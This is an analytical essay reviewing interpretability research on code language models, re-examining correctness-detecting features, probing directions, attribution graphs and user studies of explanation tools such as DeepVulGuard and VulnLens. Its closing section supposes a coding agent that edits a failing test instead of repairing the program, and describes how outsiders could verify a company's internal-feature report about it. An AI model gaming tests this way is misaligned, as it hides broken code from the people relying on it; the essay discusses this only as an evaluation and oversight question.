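A type-checker can reject a wrong annotation, but no comparable tool checks what a whole function does. Tests come closest, but developers often have few or none, so a signal inside the model that separated correct programs from incorrect ones would be very useful. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, report such a signal in Gemma-2-2b, the model that Al Atiiq and colleagues studied for vulnerabilities. They describe it as a reliable alarm for incorrect code, but its F1 of 0.821 is slightly below the 0.824 that would result from flagging every program the model wrote.

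### Four features out of 400,000

The experiment used MBPP, a set of about 1,000 short Python problems. Each prompt contained a description, three tests and the line `# Solution:`. The model wrote one program per problem without random sampling, and a program counted as correct if it passed all three tests. The experiment used half of the problems to choose features, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest for the analysis.

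Sparse autoencoders had already shown some promise for this kind of search. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), for example, used them to find safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Tahimic and Cheng applied published autoencoders for Gemma to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. This gave more than 400,000 features across 26 layers, and they discarded those that were often active on general text.

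To find a feature that predicts failure, they compared each feature's average activation $\mu$ on the problems that the model got wrong and right:

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{right}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{wrong}}/N_{\text{wrong}} + \sigma^2_{\text{right}}/N_{\text{right}}}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $N$ the number of problems. The feature with the highest $t$, 5.68, became the failure feature. Swapping the groups in the formula gave a success feature with a $t$ of 5.09. The largest $t$ among 400,000 features would typically be between 4 and 5 even if none were related to correctness, so these values are much less impressive than they would be for a single feature. The formula also averages only over problems where the feature is active, while $N$ counts all of them, which exaggerates the scores of rarely active features. Neither issue inflates the later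 results, which come from separate problems.

The features for steering were meant to be active in correct cases and inactive in incorrect ones, so each feature's score was the share of correct cases in which it was active minus the share of incorrect cases in which it was active. Even the best feature separated the two only weakly. It scored 0.221, about the same as a feature that was active in 50 percent of the correct cases and 28 percent of the incorrect ones.

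All of these features come from a hidden state that the model computes before it writes any code, so they can respond to something in the prompt that makes a mistake likely, but not to a mistake in the program. Tahimic and Cheng nevertheless describe the features as if they responded to existing code. They call the failure feature an anomaly detector, because it raises the probability of tokens such as `None`, and they say the success feature mistakes well-formatted wrong code for correct code.

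### An alarm that almost always sounds

Gemma solved 29.9 percent of the problems, so the share of wrong programs, $p$, was 0.701. If an alarm flags everything, its recall is 1 and its precision is $p$, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p} = \frac{1.402}{1.701} \approx 0.824$$

The published percentages are consistent with 388 problems, of which the model got 116 right and 272 wrong. The other counts can be calculated from the reported precision and recall.

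| Rule | Flagged | Of these, wrong | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 388 | 272 | 70.1% | 100% | 0.824 |
| Failure feature | 381 | 268 | 70.3% | 98.5% | 0.821 |
| Flag what the success feature doesn't mark as correct | 123 | 103 | 83.7% | 37.9% | 0.522 |

The failure feature flags all but seven programs, and four of those seven are wrong. A developer who used it as an alarm would have to review almost every program.

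Tahimic and Cheng consider the success feature a poor detector because its F1 for correct programs is only 0.504. Marking every program as correct would score 0.460, so this feature beats its trivial baseline, while the "reliable" feature does not beat its own. The last row of the table uses the success feature to flag errors. A developer with time to review a third of the programs would find more errors per program reviewed this way. The paper's conclusion that the model represents incorrectness but not correctness therefore rests on a difference in F1 that comes mostly from the base rate.

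AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, was about 0.6 for both features. With 116 correct and 272 incorrect programs, the sampling error is about ±0.06, so the signal is probably real but weak. Harder problems may simply have longer descriptions or rarer words, and the study didn't test how well those alone predict errors.

Tahimic and Cheng raised the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, from 0 to 1.4, and the failure feature's F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986. They conclude that errors remain detectable regardless of randomness. But temperature only affects what the model writes after the prompt, so it doesn't change the hidden state used to compute the feature. With a fixed threshold, the feature flags the same problems at every temperature, and its F1 can change only because more or fewer of the programs are wrong. A detector that flagged every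 problem would reach an F1 of 0.986 if about 97 percent of programs failed, which is plausible for a small model at such a high temperature. A rise in failures would also explain why the success feature's F1 fell.

In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, which solved 38.4 percent of the problems, the failure feature scored 0.772. Flagging everything would score 0.762.

### More programs broken than repaired

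Tahimic and Cheng then steered the model with the feature that was more often active in correct cases. This repaired 4.04 percent of the wrong programs and broke 14.66 percent of the right ones. In one repair, a function that should count characters had returned zero for each of them, and the steered version counted properly. At the actual pass rate, these percentages mean 11 repairs and 17 breakages, so the number of correct programs fell from 116 to 110. If $a$ is the model's pass rate without steering, steering helps only when

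$$0.0404\,(1-a) > 0.1466\,a$$

which requires $a$ to be below about 22 percent. The trade-off resembles those in steering for variable roles and for secure code.

Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the alarm predicts an error. But the alarm flags 381 of the 388 programs, so this would mean steering nearly all of them. Steering only the 123 programs from the last row of the table would be a better choice. If the same rates applied to them, steering would repair about four and break about three.

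They report that the repairs are statistically significant compared with no steering. This means very little, because without random sampling the unsteered model always writes the same program. Its repair rate is therefore zero by definition, and any intervention that repairs even one program will have a higher rate.

The removal test seems to give stronger evidence. The researchers changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the steering feature's direction, and 83.6 percent of the previously correct programs became incorrect. When they instead removed a control feature that was equally active in correct and incorrect cases, 19.0 percent did. They conclude that the steering direction is necessary for generating code. The table shows the published rates as counts.

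| Intervention | Repaired, of 272 | Broken, of 116 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the correct-steering direction | 11 | 17 |
| Remove the correct-steering direction | Not reported | 97 |
| Remove the incorrect-steering direction | 6 | Not reported |
| Remove the control direction | 15 | 22 |

The gap between 97 and 22 is far too large to be chance, so the two directions clearly differ, but this doesn't show that the difference has to do with correctness. Even an ordinary direction would do more damage than a randomly picked control half the time, and a single control can't show how much the damage varies between directions. The control also came from layer 1, while the steering feature came from layer 16. The experiment lacks a comparison with many random features from the same layer, as does the one in which Al Atiiq and colleagues disabled neurons.

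Without the direction, the model mostly wrote comments or nothing at all, which suggests another explanation for the failed tests. The direction raises the probability of spaces, tabs and comments, so it may help the model begin an indented block of code. A model that can't begin the block will fail every test, whether or not it can distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one.

In the control, removing a direction chosen for its irrelevance repaired 15 wrong programs, compared with 11 for deliberate steering, and broke 22 correct ones. Removing one direction is a different intervention from adding another, but the similar results suggest that many of the 11 repairs could have come simply from disturbing the model.

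### Do tests matter more than descriptions?

Tahimic and Cheng also measured how steering changed attention at the last prompt token. Correct-steering raised the share on the test cases by 14.6 percentage points, and incorrect-steering lowered it by 12.7. Both lowered the share on the description. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that successful code generation depends on attending to tests rather than descriptions, and that prompts should prioritise test examples over detailed descriptions.

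Their steering results count against this. The intervention that moved attention towards the tests lowered the number of correct programs. Incorrect-steering was so strong that the model wrote the digit 8 over and over, so the attention weights measured there came from a model that was no longer working. In the published prompt, the task is to write "a function to find the minimum cost path", but the function's name, `min_cost`, appears only in the tests. A correct program with any other name would fail every test, so a model needs to attend to the tests for the name even if it learns everything else from the description.

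In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) changed the tests themselves. They gave five other models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, descriptions that allow two interpretations. "Remove duplicates from a list", for example, doesn't specify an order. For the input `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, one prompt gave the expected output `[3, 1, 2]`, which keeps the original order, and another gave `[1, 2, 3]`, which is sorted. The prompts were otherwise identical. The study used 120 such pairs, each with three examples, built from 20 kinds of ambiguity. A model counted as switching if it wrote a program for each rule and both programs worked on new inputs.

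| Model | Rule A from tests | Rule B from tests | Switched | Rule A in words | Rule B in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 65.3% | 31.7% | 11.1% | 68.9% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 73.9% | 21.1% | 11.1% | 84.4% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.1% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 92.5% | 66.9% | 60.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 95.6% | 70.3% | 65.8% | 100% | 100% |

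The models usually followed rule A by default. When given tests for rule B, Qwen2.5-Coder still followed rule A in 65 percent of its programs. The two largest models always followed whichever rule the prompt stated in words, so their failures with tests were not due to a lack of programming ability.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because a sentence can state the whole rule, while three examples can also fit other rules. The newer models might also have used the examples better if the researchers hadn't switched off their step-by-step reasoning. Still, the result contradicts the advice to prefer examples to descriptions. It is safer to state an important requirement in words and add the tests as well.

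Tests do help on the extended version of MBPP, where Liang and colleagues kept the function's interface the same with and without them. The models solved 60 to 72 percent of the problems from the description alone and 69 to 80 percent when also given correct tests. Including the expected outputs raised the pass rate by 3.5 to 7.5 points over giving the test inputs alone. Wrong outputs lowered Qwen3.8's pass rate to 47 percent. On a set of newer, harder competition problems, correct tests made no clear difference.

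In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues chose two sets of three tests for each of 180 problems, one better at catching bugs than the other. The better sets caught 92 percent of a separate collection of faulty programs, and the worse sets caught 62 percent. Models given the better tests in the prompt did not clearly outperform models given the worse ones, with differences from −0.6 to +1.1 points. Including a test in the prompt may do little to help a model avoid the bug that running the test would expose.

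### Judging a finished program

A detector has more information when it reads the hidden state after the model has processed a complete program. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They paired correct and incorrect programs for the same task, subtracted one hidden state from the other, and found the direction along which these differences varied most. They then scored each program by projecting its hidden state onto that direction.

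The main test was to pick the one correct program from four candidates for each task. Unlike Tahimic and Cheng, the researchers compared the direction with two baselines: the average log-probability the model gives to a program's tokens, and the model's own answer when asked how correct the program is. In a second test, each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers checked how often the highest-scoring one was correct. The table shows the results on BigCodeBench, a set of realistic Python tasks, for a direction fitted on other tasks from the same benchmark.

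| Model | Quiz: token probability | Quiz: best stated confidence | Quiz: direction | Own programs: random pick | Own programs: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.7% | 28.9% | 51.1% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.0% | 41.1% | 54.4% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.8% | 24.7% | 50.3% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 6.4% | 27.3% | 56.3% | 7.6% | 6.8% |

In the quiz, the direction is correct about half the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues take this as strong evidence that models represent correctness internally. The first column suggests a different explanation, because token probability picks the correct program only 5 or 6 percent of the time, far below chance. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks, but difficulty would only make token probability uninformative, and it would then still be right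 about 25 percent of the time.

The correct option was always the benchmark's reference solution, while language models had written the three wrong ones. Models tend to assign higher probability to model-written code, so they consistently rank the wrong options higher. A direction that separates reference solutions from model-written code would therefore score well on the quiz even if it did not represent correctness.

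When the models ranked their own programs, this shortcut was unavailable, and the direction did slightly worse than a random pick for all four. The numbers are small, since 1.4 percent of 367 tasks is five programs, so this doesn't prove the direction is useless, but there is no sign of the large advantage it had in the quiz.

On the easier HumanEval problems, ranking worked somewhat better. Averaged over the four models, the top-ranked program was correct 56 percent of the time with a direction fitted on HumanEval, 57 percent with token probability and 54 percent with a random pick. Directions fitted on other data gave erratic results. For Qwen2.5-Coder, one fitted on five invented tasks reached 85 percent, while one fitted on MBPP problems reached 28 percent, far below the 65 percent from a random pick. A team with no tests to run would do about as well with token probability, which needs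 no fitting, as with a fitted direction.

### Pairs that differ only in the bug

Some of the same researchers then studied what the direction depends on by testing 576 combinations of models, data, prompts and ways of computing it (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*). Using the difference between the average hidden states of correct and incorrect programs was the only choice that was better on both benchmarks. Reading the hidden state at the last token worked best on HumanEval, while averaging over the whole program worked best on BigCodeBench. The directions again transferred poorly between datasets. In the BigCodeBench quiz, average accuracy was 52 percent with directions fitted on BigCodeBench itself, 35 percent with directions fitted on MBPP problems and 22 percent with directions fitted on invented tasks.

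Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues also built pairs without the authorship shortcut. They made one small change to a reference solution, such as replacing `a + b` with `a - b` or deleting a statement, and kept the result if it failed the tests. A direction fitted on such pairs ranked the original above its faulty copy in 83.3 percent of new pairs on BigCodeBench and 71.6 percent on HumanEval, where guessing would give 50 percent. But in the four-way quiz the same directions were right only 19.6 percent of the time on BigCodeBench, below chance, and 47.6 percent on HumanEval. The researchers conclude that distinguishing a program from its own faulty copy is a different property from judging independent programs.

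Both BigCodeBench results may have a simpler explanation. A random change usually makes code look less natural, so a direction that tracks how natural a program looks would separate the originals from their faulty copies. In the quiz, the wrong answers look more natural to the models than the reference solution does, so the same direction would tend to choose a wrong answer. Length could also help separate the pairs, since statement deletion was the most common change on BigCodeBench and produced about 31 percent of the faulty copies. Scoring the same pairs by token probability and by length would test both ideas.

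Part of the poor result came from the choice of layer. When the researchers chose the layer using quiz questions instead of faulty copies, accuracy on BigCodeBench rose from 19.6 to 32.9 percent. That is above chance but far below the 56.7 percent they got by fitting on pairs of reference solutions and model-written failures, which contain the authorship shortcut.

A fair test would use only programs written by one model, with at least one that passes and one that fails for each task. Each comparison would then hold task difficulty and the model constant, and using token probability as a baseline would show how much information the hidden states add.

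### CodeCircuit

In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the model's computation as a whole instead of one direction. They replaced each MLP in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2b with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates the MLP's output using a small number of active features. They drew an attribution graph for every line of code. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible next tokens and the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder does not reproduce. Each connection shows how much one node contributes to another, with the attention weights held fixed.

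Each graph was summarised as a list of numbers, including its number of nodes and connections, how densely the nodes are connected, and how certain the model was about the next token. A set of decision trees learned to predict from these numbers whether the line was correct. The AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java, compared with 0.43 to 0.59 for scores such as token probability.

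The labels make these results hard to interpret. They came from GPT-4o, not from tests, and He and colleagues told it that once a line violates the task, all later lines count as wrong too. If the first mistake in a ten-line program is on line 4, lines 4 to 10 are all labelled wrong, even if six of them are fine. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labelled wrong. Suppose a fifth of all ten-line programs go wrong, with the first mistake equally likely on any line. Predicting errors from the line number alone would then give an AUROC of about 0.67, better than every baseline in the study and close to CodeCircuit's result for Java.

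The graphs probably reveal the line number, because they include nodes for the text before the line and tend to grow as that text gets longer. He and colleagues should therefore have given the same decision trees the line number, the line's length and the model's token probabilities, and measured how much adding the graphs improved the predictions. They also don't describe how they divided the lines between training and testing. If lines from the same program were in both sets, the predictions could partly depend on which program a line came from.

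Classifiers trained on one language and tested on another had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.62, compared with 0.51 to 0.56 for the highest token probability. This gain of 2 to 6 points suggests that most of what the classifiers learned applies to only one language, although He et al. call the result robust generalisation and evidence of universal patterns of error.

The paper also claims, from one worked example, that the graphs can be used to repair code. In a binary search, the model wrote `high = mid` where it needed `high = mid - 1`, which can make the loop run forever. Suppressing one feature, which the researchers interpreted as a tendency towards "greedy matching", produced the correct line. The paper doesn't report how often such repairs succeeded or how many programs they broke. In the earlier experiment, removing an irrelevant direction also repaired 15 of Gemma's programs, so one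 repair is not evidence that this feature caused the bug.

### When the right answer is outvoted

For very simple errors, researchers can find the right answer inside a model that gives the wrong one. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven models with up to 7 billion parameters close brackets. After `print(str(str(str(123`, for example, a model should output `))))`, which its tokeniser treats as a single token. All seven models were always right when one or two brackets were missing, but most did badly with three or four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right.

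The residual stream is a sum, so one can approximately split each token's final score into contributions from individual attention heads and MLP neurons. Rai and colleagues checked which of these components gave the right bracket token a higher score than the three alternatives. In CodeLlama 7B, 27 of 1,024 heads did so at least 70 percent of the time for one of the four bracket counts, six for two, and one for all four. That last head, in layer 30, was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96 percent. The head attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open.

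An invented example shows how a model can contain such a head and still be wrong:

| Contribution to | `)))` | `))))` |
|---|---|---|
| One reliable head | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Ten unreliable components together | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The unreliable components together outweigh the head. Multiplying the head's contribution by 1.5 changes the totals to 3.75 and 4.0, and the model gives the right answer. Rai and colleagues did essentially this, ranking components by their reliability on training examples and amplifying the most reliable ones. In some models, this raised accuracy on the bracket task from 0 to around 100 percent without harming general coding ability.

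This is better evidence than a probe would give, because the components write directly to the output and amplifying them changes the answer. It is less clear that the other components are "faulty", as Rai and colleagues call them. A head that is right only when one bracket is missing may be useful for that case, and many of these components raise the scores of several bracket tokens at once. All the examples follow the same pattern, so a head could succeed by recognising how many times `str(` occurs, without tracking brackets in general.

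The method requires knowing the right answers for hundreds of similar lines in order to find out which components are reliable. These answers are easy to get for brackets, but a parser will catch bracket errors without looking inside the model. When the algorithm is wrong, there is no short list of alternative tokens to compare, and a component that is reliable for one programming problem may not be reliable for the next.

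## Explanations in developers' tools: what they add to trust

A signal inside a model helps a developer only if it leads to better decisions about code. Developers rarely see such signals directly, because their tools show a highlighted line, a confidence score or a paragraph of text, any of which can make an alert more convincing whether or not it is right. Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) tried all three in *Closing the Gap*, where 17 professional developers at Microsoft ran a vulnerability detector called DeepVulGuard on their own projects. The developers found only 18 percent of its alerts useful, but more than half wanted to keep using it.

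### A detector with a second opinion

DeepVulGuard runs inside a code editor and combines two models, CodeBERT and GPT-4. CodeBERT, fine-tuned on more than 1.3 million alerts from the static analyser CodeQL, predicts whether code has a vulnerability, which tokens cause it, and which of 27 types it is. GPT-4 then receives the code with the suspicious line marked and checks whether that type of vulnerability is really there. If GPT-4 confirms it, the developer gets the alert, a confidence score and GPT-4's explanation, and can ask for a fix.

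GPT-4 is given only the line and the type, so its explanation can't show the developer why CodeBERT raised the alarm. The explanation is a second opinion about the code, and a useful one, since filtering the alerts with GPT-4 improved precision by over 20 percent.

On SVEN, a benchmark of vulnerabilities from Python projects, the two models together reached a precision of 80 percent and a recall of 32 percent. An alarm counted as correct only if it also had the right vulnerability type and line. At that recall, if 50 of 1,000 functions were vulnerable, the tool would find 16 of them and miss 34. If the precision stayed at 80 percent, it would raise only 4 false alarms.

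But precision depends on how common vulnerabilities are, and they are probably much more common in a benchmark built from them than in ordinary code. Suppose half of the tested functions were vulnerable. The tool would find 32 of every 100 vulnerable functions, and at 80 percent precision it would also wrongly flag 8 of every 100 sound ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 76 of 950 sound functions.

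| Assumption | Alarms | Correct | False | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision stays at 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 | 34 |
| Tool flags 8% of sound functions | 92 | 16 | 76 | 34 |

In the second row, 17 percent of the alarms are correct.

### What the developers accepted and rejected

The participants had a median of 11 years' experience, and more than half had expertise in building static analysers. They first tried the tool on a small web server with a known vulnerability, then on security-critical parts of their own code, thinking aloud for an average of 28 minutes. They scanned 24 projects totalling over 1.7 million lines of code, which produced 170 alerts and 50 suggested fixes.

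Developers gave direct feedback on 51 alerts that had passed the GPT-4 filter. They considered 18 percent useful and rejected 51 percent because the tool lacked context. In one case, it warned that an attacker could control the address a function redirects users to, but the developer knew that the address came from an internal database. The remaining 31 percent were harmless patterns, such as constant strings wrongly flagged as passwords.

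The 18 percent is close to the 17 percent in the table, so the base rate could explain it, but so could the programming languages. SVEN contains Python, while most participants worked in C# or TypeScript, which together made up only 6 percent of the training data. A warning can also be correct without being useful. One participant agreed that a warning about a key file described a vulnerability but dismissed it because an attacker who could read that file could read other passwords too. Nobody knew how many vulnerabilities the projects contained, so the study can't show how many the tool missed.

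Participants found a quarter of the 24 suggested fixes useful. A common complaint was that a fix ignored the project's own code. For example, the tool proposed elaborate input cleaning for an endpoint that deletes a room by its number, but the developer would have preferred to check that the input was a number.

About a third of the comments on the written explanations were positive, and 42 percent called them too wordy. Another 11 percent pointed out contradictions, such as an explanation that advised against an insecure function that the suggested fix used. One developer would rather have read the fix than the explanation, which makes sense because developers can test a fix by running it.

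The highlighting came from CodeBERT itself, and it caused distrust for a different reason. It sometimes began in the middle of a word, which made one developer wonder whether it was on the wrong line. Extending the highlight to cover a whole expression would make it look better but wouldn't make the detector more accurate. Participants mostly used the confidence score to decide which alerts to read first, but 39 percent of the comments about the score showed confusion about its meaning.

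In the study by Steenhoek and colleagues, 53 percent of participants said they trusted the alerts, and 30 percent reported losing trust after frequent false alarms, which was reasonable. The study had no group that received the alerts without explanations, so it is unknown whether the explanations helped anyone tell good alerts from bad ones.

### Liking an explanation

Palacio, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) compared different explanations in *Towards More Trustworthy and Interpretable LLMs for Code through Syntax-Grounded Explanations*. Their method, ASTrust, averages the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens it wrote within each part of the syntax tree. A developer can then see, for example, that the model was unsure about a parameter's type.

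Suppose a model completes `last_price` with `count + 1` instead of `count - 1`, and gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90. The wrong operator scores very low, but the average for the whole expression is 0.65. Palacio and colleagues treat 0.6 and above as confident in their comparison of models. These averages are easier to read than individual token scores, but they can hide the one token that matters. They also show only how strongly the model expected the code, not why it did.

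In the human study, 27 people each completed one of four surveys, and the researchers kept 24 responses. Each survey showed four Python completions by a model with 1.3 billion parameters. One survey had no explanation, one showed the token probabilities in a row, and two showed trees. The reported percentages are consistent with groups of six or seven people for each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Information at least slightly useful | Easy to read | Called the model highly reliable |
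|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in a row | 75% | 29% | 29% |
| Tree of the generated code | 68% | 57% | 0% |
| Tree of the whole program | 63% | 17% | 0% |

Palacio and colleagues conclude that participants viewed the trees most favourably, but the first column contradicts this. They also conclude that the trees were best for judging the model's reliability, because nobody who saw a tree called the model highly reliable. Only two of the 20 participants did, both in the token group. If those two would have given that answer whatever they saw, both would end up in the token group by chance 11 percent of the time.

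All four examples contained an error, so an explanation that made people suspicious of everything would have looked best. To measure how well people decided, the researchers would also have needed to include correct programs and count how many errors each group found and how much correct code it rejected.

Whether developers agree with an explanation doesn't measure its quality. CodeQ, a method described in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025), explains a model's outputs in terms of syntax. In its user study, 78 percent of participants found the explanations informative, but only 53.6 percent agreed with the model's rationales for code completion. If a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation will show it, and a competent developer should disagree with the model's reasoning.

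### Following advice that is always right

In a more recent experiment, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine real changes to a Python project, and recorded their decisions. GPT-4o gave a recommendation for each change. Participants saw only the recommendation for three changes and also got review comments for another three. For the last three, they could also open longer explanations attached to highlighted code.

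| What participants saw | Trust, out of 5 | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| With review comments | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| With comments and explanations in the code | 3.99 | 77.5% |

Participants reported the most trust with the fullest explanations, but followed the advice most often with comments alone. The differences in trust between the first and last rows and in agreement between the first two rows are statistically significant, but the difference in agreement between the last two rows could be due to chance. A fault in the shuffling also paired some changes with certain conditions more often than with others, so part of the effect may come from the changes themselves.

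The recommendation always matched the project's actual decision. Measured against those decisions, the comments raised the share of good decisions by 22.5 percentage points. But a participant who agreed with every recommendation would have scored 100 percent, so the experiment can't show whether the comments made participants better at judging recommendations.

Let $q$ be the share of recommendations that are right, $a_r$ the share of right ones that a developer follows, and $a_w$ the share of wrong ones. The share of good decisions is

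$$q\,a_r + (1-q)(1-a_w)$$

The experiment measured only $a_r$, the acceptance rate for correct advice. Suppose comments persuade people whether or not the advice is correct, so that $a_w$, the acceptance rate for wrong advice, also rises from 66.7 to 89.2 percent. Comments would then help if the advice is right more than half the time and do harm if it is right less than half the time. For a tool like DeepVulGuard, where developers found 18 percent of the alerts useful, such comments would lower the share of good decisions from 39 to 25 percent. An explanation makes trust more warranted only if it widens the gap between $a_r$ and $a_w$.

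Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose a follow-up that includes wrong recommendations. They also suggest that fuller explanations prompt more scrutiny, and every comment that expressed doubt about GPT-4o's reasoning came from the condition with the fullest explanations. One participant noticed that the reasoning seemed to contradict the recommendation and accepted a change that GPT-4o had advised rejecting. The project had also rejected that change, but the same scrutiny might have prevented a mistake if the advice had been flawed.

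### Explanations as input for a detector

A detector can also use written explanations. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents VulnLens, in which GPT-5.4 describes each C or C++ function from seven angles, including data flow, memory access and control flow. GPT-5.4 is instructed not to say whether the function is safe. A second model, with 7 billion parameters, encodes the code and the descriptions, and small trained layers combine them to predict the label.

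One function in the emulator QEMU reads an array at a stored index and then increases the index. Given only the code, GPT-5.4 classified the function as sound. In a separate description of the memory access, it wrote that no visible check kept the index within the array. VulnLens flagged the function, and the developers fixed it by adding such a check.

Trad and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 functions from PrimeVul and tested it on 526, about half of them vulnerable. The last two columns apply their results to 1,000 functions, 50 of them vulnerable.

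| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Found, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and explanations | 75.5% | 77.2% | 41 | 300 |
| Trained on code only | 67.9% | 69.9% | 37 | 362 |
| Explanations withheld after training | 71.3% | 67.1% | 29 | 143 |
| Trained on explanations of other functions | 62.0% | 66.8% | 38 | 493 |

The comparison between the first two rows is the fairest, and it shows that the explanations help. In the third row, withholding the explanations lowers F1 by 10.1 points, but the detector is still more accurate than the one trained on code only. The main change is that it flags fewer functions. This is hard to see from F1 because flagging every function in this test would score 67.2 percent. Trad and colleagues rightly warn that the third row measures how much the trained detector relies on the explanations, not how much they help.

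It is less clear which parts of the explanations the detector uses. Two reviewers rated 98 and 99.5 percent of a sample of GPT-5.4's explanations as fully correct, but only 58 and 66 percent of those by a smaller model. Yet with the smaller model's explanations, the detector's F1 was 76.4 percent, less than a point lower than with GPT-5.4's. The detector may pick up phrases such as "no visible check" and ignore the rest. GPT-5.4 also received the project and file name, so it might have recognised some published vulnerabilities. Renaming the functions and removing the project's name would test that.

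These explanations were useful even though they can't describe the detector's reasoning, since GPT-5.4 wrote them before the detector made its prediction. They describe the code, and a developer can benefit from such descriptions in the same way. With the invented `buf` detector, for example, a note that `count` may be 0 would help the developer fix the bug but would give no reason to trust the detector's next alarm.

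### Four uses and their cheaper alternatives

To help a team choose between two models, an internal measurement would have to add to what ordinary test scores already predict about how the models perform on the team's own code. Attention did not do this for documentation, where GraphCodeBERT attended to the expected tokens but wrote worse comments than CodeBERT. The team can more easily run both models on recent code from its own projects, using tests to check generated programs and pairs of faulty and repaired functions to check detectors. A trial with a few developers also helps. Fifty-minute sessions with developers exposed problems with DeepVulGuard that its benchmark score had not.

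Highlighting a line can help a developer fix a bug or help someone audit the detector. For fixing the bug, the line has to be the faulty one, whether or not the detector relied on it. For an audit, changing the line has to change the prediction. Measures such as Detection Alignment address the first purpose but are often read as evidence for the second. A static analyser already names a line and the rule that the code breaks. In the VulnLens test, the analyser Cppcheck flagged 17 of the 266 vulnerable functions and only one of the 260 sound ones, so its warnings are worth checking, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a function is sound. (It received each function in a separate file, which probably put it at a disadvantage.) A failing test that reaches the line is better still, because it shows that the bug is real. Several of DeepVulGuard's first participants wanted a chat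 function, partly to get examples of inputs that trigger the problem.

Warnings of likely errors in generated code have to beat both the simple rule of flagging everything and that of flagging the programs with the lowest token probabilities. The error-predicting features found in Gemma did not beat flagging everything. The warnings also have to save time. A team can measure this by giving reviewers a mixture of correct and incorrect programs and counting the errors they find per hour with and without the warnings. Compiling the code, checking its types and running the existing tests take very little effort, so a warning is only worth adding for errors that these checks miss.

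Interpretability may be most useful for correcting training data, because a shortcut found in a model can often be traced to a flaw in the examples. The evidence must show three things: the cue predicts the label in the data, changing only the cue changes the model's answer, and a model retrained on corrected data stops responding to the cue without learning a new shortcut. *VISION* shows why the third is necessary, since its counterfactual edits may have introduced a new shortcut. Much of the work on the first needs no neural network. Counting words, comparing lengths, removing duplicates and checking 100 labels by hand exposed most of the known problems in vulnerability datasets. DeepVulGuard's trouble with C# and TypeScript could have been predicted from a list of the programming languages in its training data.

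### Small models in the studies, large agents in the tools

Most open interpretability research on code models uses models with up to about 12 billion parameters. Commercial coding agents in 2026 are far larger and work across whole repositories. If an agent makes a faulty change to `last_price`, the cause may be that it never opened a relevant file, and a probe on the final line of code would not reveal that.

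The methods may carry over to commercial agents better than the findings. Ablation, patching and sparse autoencoders work in principle on any transformer whose hidden states are available, but a direction found in a small Gemma model doesn't show which direction to look for in a commercial agent. Outsiders usually can't access a commercial agent's hidden states anyway. Gao and colleagues decided against using SHAP in their experiment, partly because it mainly suits smaller, accessible models. They used explanations that GPT-4o wrote itself, and they note that these may be after-the-fact rationalisations.

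Companies can use a system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks, to publish what they find inside their own models. Suppose a company reported that a certain feature becomes active when its coding agent is about to edit a failing test instead of repairing the program. Outsiders couldn't measure the feature, but they could build repositories with failing tests and count how often the agent edits them. They could also vary the task, for example by making the test file read-only or stating that the tests are correct, and see whether the behaviour changes as the company's account predicts.

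They would have to rely on the company's report for the internal claim. The report would be much easier to assess if it stated how many tasks there were, how often the feature was active in harmless sessions, whether the researchers chose the feature on one set of tasks and tested it on another, and what happened when they suppressed random features that were similarly active. An independent evaluator with access to the hidden states could repeat the measurement on tasks the company had not chosen.
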